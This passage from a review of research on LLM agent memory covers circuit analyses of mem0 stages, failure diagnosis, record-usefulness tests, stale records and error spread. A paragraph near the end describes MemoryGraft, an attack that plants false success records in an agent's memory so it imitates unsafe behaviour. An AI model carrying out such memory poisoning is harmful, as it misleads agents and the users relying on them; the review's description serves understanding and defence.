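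They then set the ten most recurrent features to zero in 60 prompts that they had put aside, and measured the average change in the probability of the predicted word. For comparison, they did the same with random active features from the same layers. The *causal gap* is the difference between the two:

$$\text{gap} = \big|\,\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\,\big|.$$

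In the smallest model's manage call, removing the circuit lowered the probability by 0.209 and removing random features raised it by 0.050, a gap of 0.259. The table shows the gaps for all the models, including two from Google's Gemma-3 family.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
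| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest Qwen-3 model, the gaps for writing and reading are indistinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can select what to do with a record before they can reliably extract or use the fact in it. That would explain the lost car, since the model would be selecting "update" without a good representation of what it was replacing.

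The evidence for this order is weaker than it appears in the table. When the 0.6B model ran the whole loop, it still recovered 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions correctly. Removing its write and read features barely changed either figure, so the model must extract and use some facts in a way the method doesn't detect. Attention is the obvious candidate, because recording a fact largely means copying words from the conversation, and the analysis keeps attention fixed. Mao and colleagues therefore limit their claim of "no detectable signal" to the MLPs.

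The results also depend on the output format. The researchers repeated the analysis with A-MEM, a system that writes keywords, a one-sentence context and tags instead of plain facts. The smallest model's write features already had a sizeable effect in A-MEM, so the claimed order holds only for mem0. In mem0, the write prompt stops after the word "User", and the next word tends to be a verb. An experiment that lowers the probability of "drives" therefore tests only a small part of recording that a user drives a Honda Civic.

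Some of the gaps are smaller in larger models, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their circuits are weaker. Removing 100 write features instead of ten increased the gap in the 8B model from 0.224 to 0.358, while the gap in the 4B model stayed near 0.7. Writing seems to depend on more features in the 8B model.

### A shared hub in the late layers

In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, the write and read circuits share a cluster of features in the last few layers. Mao and colleagues call this cluster a hub, and in the 8B model it has about ten features. When that model extracts a fact from "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii", the circuit runs from features for the speaker in layer 22, through features for "planning" in layer 28, to the hub in layer 34. Removing the hub during reading lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as removing a random feature from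 the same layer.

Mao and colleagues next copied the activity of ten hub features from a source prompt into an unrelated prompt. In the 8B model, copying between two read prompts changed 110 of 200 predictions. Copying from read prompts into write prompts changed 185, and copying from write prompts into read prompts changed 20. Copying other features in those layers changed none. No prediction switched to the source prompt's answer, so they conclude that the hub carries some state that depends on the context, but not the answer itself.

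This shows that the 8B model depends on the hub, but not what the hub encodes. Activity from an unrelated prompt could disrupt the answer whatever the hub normally represents. The transplant by Kale and colleagues was more informative, because the answer followed the copied key "Alice" into the new story. The hub test also worked only in the 8B model. Copying between read prompts changed none of 200 predictions in the 4B model and ten in the 14B model.

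Mao and colleagues also argue that the hub is part of the base model's general machinery for using text in its prompt, and that presenting facts as "memories" engages a special direction within the hub. The first claim has some support, because the same hub feature appeared in all three stages of A-MEM at 8B. The evidence for the second is inconsistent. Adding the direction should make the model favour a memory over what it learned in training, and it did so in the 14B model. In the 8B model, adding it at the same strength shifted the model slightly towards the memory in one experiment (+0.10 on a logarithmic scale) and strongly away from it in another (−2.30).

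If the circuits carry out the extraction, amplifying them might reduce errors. The researchers tested this in the complete loop with a larger set of write and read features. Multiplying the features' activity by five raised the share of recovered facts from 90.0% to 93.2% in the 8B model but cut it from 83.8% to 21.8% in the 4B model. In the 14B model, removing the features raised the share from 92.2% to 96.8%, although removing ten write features had clearly lowered the probability of the predicted word. A feature's effect on one word in one call therefore does not reliably predict what the agent stores.

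### Finding the stage that failed

Mao and colleagues had more success using the circuits for diagnosis. For each wrong answer, they rebuilt the final read prompt and removed 30 features typical of writing, then 30 typical of managing, then 30 typical of reading. They identified the faulty stage as the one whose features, when removed, most reduced the probability of the model's answer. On 193 failures of the 8B model in LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, this method was right 76.2% of the time. A language model that read the full log was right 73.1% of the time, and a probe trained on hidden states was right 67.4% of the time.

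The circuit method correctly diagnosed six more of the 193 failures than the language-model judge did, a difference too small to show that it is better. The reported baseline of 51.0% for always guessing the most common stage doesn't fit the data, since that stage accounts for 79 of the 193 failures, or 41%. On two other benchmarks the method was right 68.3% and 72.5% of the time. When the system retrieved ten records instead of five, at either the manage or the read stage, accuracy on LongMemEval fell to about 66%.

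It isn't clear why the method works. In the roof rack example, the write error happened in a separate call in January, and the model's activity from that call no longer exists. Removing write features from the June call can only show how the model handles the June prompt. Prompts that lack the fact may tend to engage different features from prompts that contain it, but Mao and colleagues don't show how an error in one call leaves a trace in another. They also traced the circuits on correct cases and then used them to diagnose failures, where the model may be computing something else.

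The diagnosis has no category for retrieval errors, so if the Civic is in the store but the search misses it, the researchers label the failure a read error. An engineer then has to look at the prompt to know whether to fix the search or the model. The method is still easy to apply to logged failures, because it needs only the final prompt and a few extra runs of the model, and no list of correct facts.

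### Measuring what a record contributes

The simplest test of a record is to delete it and ask the question again. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, show when this fails. A record can affect the answer only if the search puts it into the prompt. Deleting a record that the search would have missed anyway leaves the prompt unchanged, so the record appears to be worthless. They write the usefulness of record $m$ for question $q$ as

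$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \text{ retrieved} \mid q)\times U_R(m \mid q),$$

where $U_R$ is the improvement in the answer when the record is in the prompt. Suppose that including the Civic would raise the chance of a good answer about roof racks from 0.1 to 0.9, so $U_R = 0.8$. If the search never finds it, the measured usefulness is 0, and an agent that deletes useless records to save space would delete the car.

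The search missed 54% of the records needed to answer questions in the LongMemEval benchmark and 67% in LoCoMo, a similar one. In mem0, the median rank of the missed records was 139 out of 291. When Behnam and Wang added or removed records at random, the prompt stayed the same 52.2% of the time. Deleting records by their estimated usefulness was no better than deleting them at random.

To solve this, they reserve a few places in the prompt for records chosen at random. With two reserved places, 90 questions and a pool of 32 records, each record appears five or six times, whether or not the search would have retrieved it. The investigator can then compare the answers with and without that record. This raised the probability that a needed record scored higher than an unneeded one from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The probability rose to 0.78 when they estimated usefulness separately for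 each question.

However, a record's average usefulness on past questions didn't predict its usefulness on new ones. That makes sense for the record about the Civic, which matters a great deal for questions about roof racks but not at all for questions about restaurants. A catalogue that gave each stored record a single "importance" score would hide this variation.

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses a similar test to choose which records to put in the prompt. The model answers the question without any record, with one candidate record, and with an altered version of that record. If $s$ is the score of each answer, then

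$$\text{utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}.$$

The method keeps a record if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. Srivastava tested it on 87 questions, using stores that contained useful, irrelevant and deliberately misleading records. Useful records had an average utility of 0.307, irrelevant ones −0.009 and misleading ones −0.033. The method never kept a misleading record.

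These results don't show that an agent could select its own records in this way. The scores depend on the correct answer, which an agent doesn't have when choosing, and the method also used labels that marked the misleading records. Testing records one at a time can miss those that help only in combination, such as "the user drives a Civic" and "Civics before 2022 need the smaller rack". Srivastava describes the stability rule as rejecting records whose benefit disappears when someone alters them, but such a record has a high stability score and passes. Whether it should pass depends on the alteration, since the benefit ought to disappear if the altered record names a different car.

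The selection of records made little difference to the answers. The method scored 0.846, against 0.845 for the best alternative and 0.839 for an ordinary similarity search. The similarity search had put misleading records into the prompt in almost every case where it could, which works out to 53 of 54. But its three-record prompts usually included a useful record too, and the model seems to have relied mostly on that. An investigator who found a false record in the prompt therefore couldn't assume that it had affected the answer.

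### Records that are no longer true

A stored record such as "The user drives a Honda Civic" reads the same before and after the user sells the car. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) asked what information a store must include for an agent to know that the store contains a record the agent should no longer use. They tested this before the agent retrieved anything, because an agent that finds an old plan but not the record of its cancellation has no reason to look further.

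The researchers gave a model a question and a summary of the store. The summary showed how many records were active, superseded, retracted or expired, and listed topics such as "trip plan" without their contents. The researchers asked each of 148 questions about three versions of the same store, so that the model couldn't infer the answer from the question's wording alone. For a question about a trip to the Brazilian Carnival, the trip was still on in one version, cancelled in another, and absent from the third.

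By default, the summary listed the topics of superseded records but gave only counts of retracted and expired ones. Cancelling the trip raised the count of retracted records from zero to one, but the summary did not show which plan had been cancelled. Two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku 4.5, did not use such counts, and their scores hardly changed when the researchers deleted the counts. Three stronger models did use them, and their scores fell by 0.28 to 0.33 when the researchers moved the extra count to another version of the store.

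Naming the affected topics in every state helped more. Haiku's score rose from 0.76 to 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A simple program that compared the question with the listed names, without a language model, improved about as much, from 0.77 to 0.88. All the readers tested did worse when they had to rely on what one real memory system recorded about its own contents. On a larger set of questions, Haiku fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the simple program from 0.75 to 0.59.

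What the store had recorded limited the models in these tests, and studying the models' features would not have revealed that limit. The stores were synthetic, though, and Mullick and Tüzün measured only whether the models recognised the problem, not whether they then answered correctly.

### Whether the specific fact matters

Changing a record can alter an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the fact in it. Luo, Xie and colleagues designed controls for this in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) and applied them to simulated robots. They replaced a memory with an exact copy, a copy with stored numbers changed by the smallest possible amount, a different record containing the same fact, and a record containing a different fact. If the agent uses the fact, the last replacement should change its behaviour more than the others.

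In one task, the robot sees which of two drawers an object is in. It then goes through other episodes, and finally has to open the correct drawer when both are closed and nothing it can see reveals the answer. Without memory, it chose the correct drawer in 53.0% of 202 trials and completed the task in 39.1%. With memory, it chose correctly every time and completed the task in 74.3%. The remaining failures came from the arm's movements, since a robot that was told the correct drawer did no better.

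A fixed program, not a language model, used the stored record to choose a drawer. Luo and colleagues confirmed in a separate test that the program used the specific fact. The table compares this system with a robot that had to remember a colour and whose memory was a learned bank of vectors.

| Replacement | Drawer choices changed (401 trials) | Colour-task outcomes changed (388 trials) |
|---|---|---|
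| Exact copy | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest numerical change | 0% | 11.9% |
| Different record, same fact | 0% | 13.1% |
| Different fact | 100% | 14.2% |

In the colour task, the last replacement changed the remembered colour and altered one outcome in seven, but almost any change to the memory had nearly the same effect. Changing the remembered colour added an estimated 1.0 percentage point (90% interval −2.3 to 4.4). An investigator who had tried only that replacement might have concluded that the robot used the remembered colour.

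The colour task was a poor test of memory use, because the robot saw the colour again before it had to act and still performed close to chance. The exact copies also bypassed the procedure that installed the other replacements, so that procedure may have caused some of the changes. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found no evidence that the learned banks' effects depended on specific facts. The same doubt applies to any study that edits a memory or a hidden state and reports only that behaviour changed.

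### Whether agents use their recorded experience

Some agents store records of earlier tasks as well as facts about a user. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raw experience, a full record of the steps in a successful attempt, from condensed experience, a short lesson that a model has drawn from earlier attempts. The paper calls an agent faithful to its experience if changing that experience changes what the agent does.

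The researchers tested four systems on question answering, mathematics, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the condensed lessons, swapped them for irrelevant ones, or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

Emptying the raw records or swapping them for unrelated ones substantially reduced performance on most tasks. The drop after emptying them shows that the agents had been benefiting from their contents, whereas an unrelated record might lower performance only by misleading the agent. Most changes to the lessons made little or no difference. The same pattern appeared in six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

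One possible explanation is that the agents ignored the lessons because they had something better. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols had a negligible effect or helped slightly. The benefit may have come from having a block of text in that part of the prompt. Someone who read the sensible advice in the store and saw that success had risen would naturally assume that the advice was the cause.

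Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to vague lessons, to models that favour the immediate context over retrieved text, and to tasks that models can already do without help. They judged the effects mainly from average success rates, which can miss changes in behaviour. In the three-colour version of the robot task, replacing the fact changed 16.1% of individual outcomes but shifted the success rate by only 3.6 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of the agents that seemed to ignore their lessons may likewise have acted differently without succeeding more or less often, and comparing their actions step by step would show whether they did.

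### How a wrong record spreads

Resetting a hidden state removes its errors, but an error in a stored record can last until something corrects it. In mem0, the agent saves each session's records before the next session begins, and later manage calls compare new facts with them, so even rare mistakes accumulate. If each comparison had a 1% chance of wrongly overwriting the Civic record, that record would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 comparisons.

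An error can also produce new records. Suppose the store contains a false record that the user drives a Toyota, and the agent recommends a rack "for your Toyota". If she doesn't object, the write call may extract the Toyota from that conversation as a new fact. The store would then contain two records that seem to confirm each other. When A-MEM processes a new record, it can also rewrite the context and tags of similar ones, so a mistake can spread that way too.

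Srivastava describes earlier work on MemoryGraft, an attack that plants false records of successful attempts in an agent's memory. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves these records and imitates the unsafe behaviour they describe. Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that a detailed false record would be more dangerous than false general advice, because agents follow detailed records more closely.

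Agents that share a store can affect one another in the same way. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in which it had to explain, among other things, the messages and files that agents had left for each other.

Whether an error spreads depends on the store's own update rule. If $M_s$ is the store at the start of session $s$ and $c_s$ is the conversation, the loop computes

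$$M_{s+1} = F(M_s, c_s).$$

Suppose two agents both have the false Toyota record, and the user mentions her Civic in every session. One agent updates contradicted records, so it will correct the error at the next mention, much as the $\tanh$ agent recovered from a disturbance. The other keeps the older record and will go on recommending racks for a Toyota. Their stores are identical at the start, so we can't tell from the records which agent will recover.

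None of the experiments described above follows a single false record through later sessions. A direct test would run two copies of an agent through the same twenty conversations, with the false record in only one copy's store, and compare the stores at the end. The investigator could then delete the original false record and ask that copy about the car. If it still answered "Toyota", the error would have spread to other records. She could find them by deleting the records that mention the car, first one at a time and then in groups, because if two records contain the same error, deleting only one may not change the answer.
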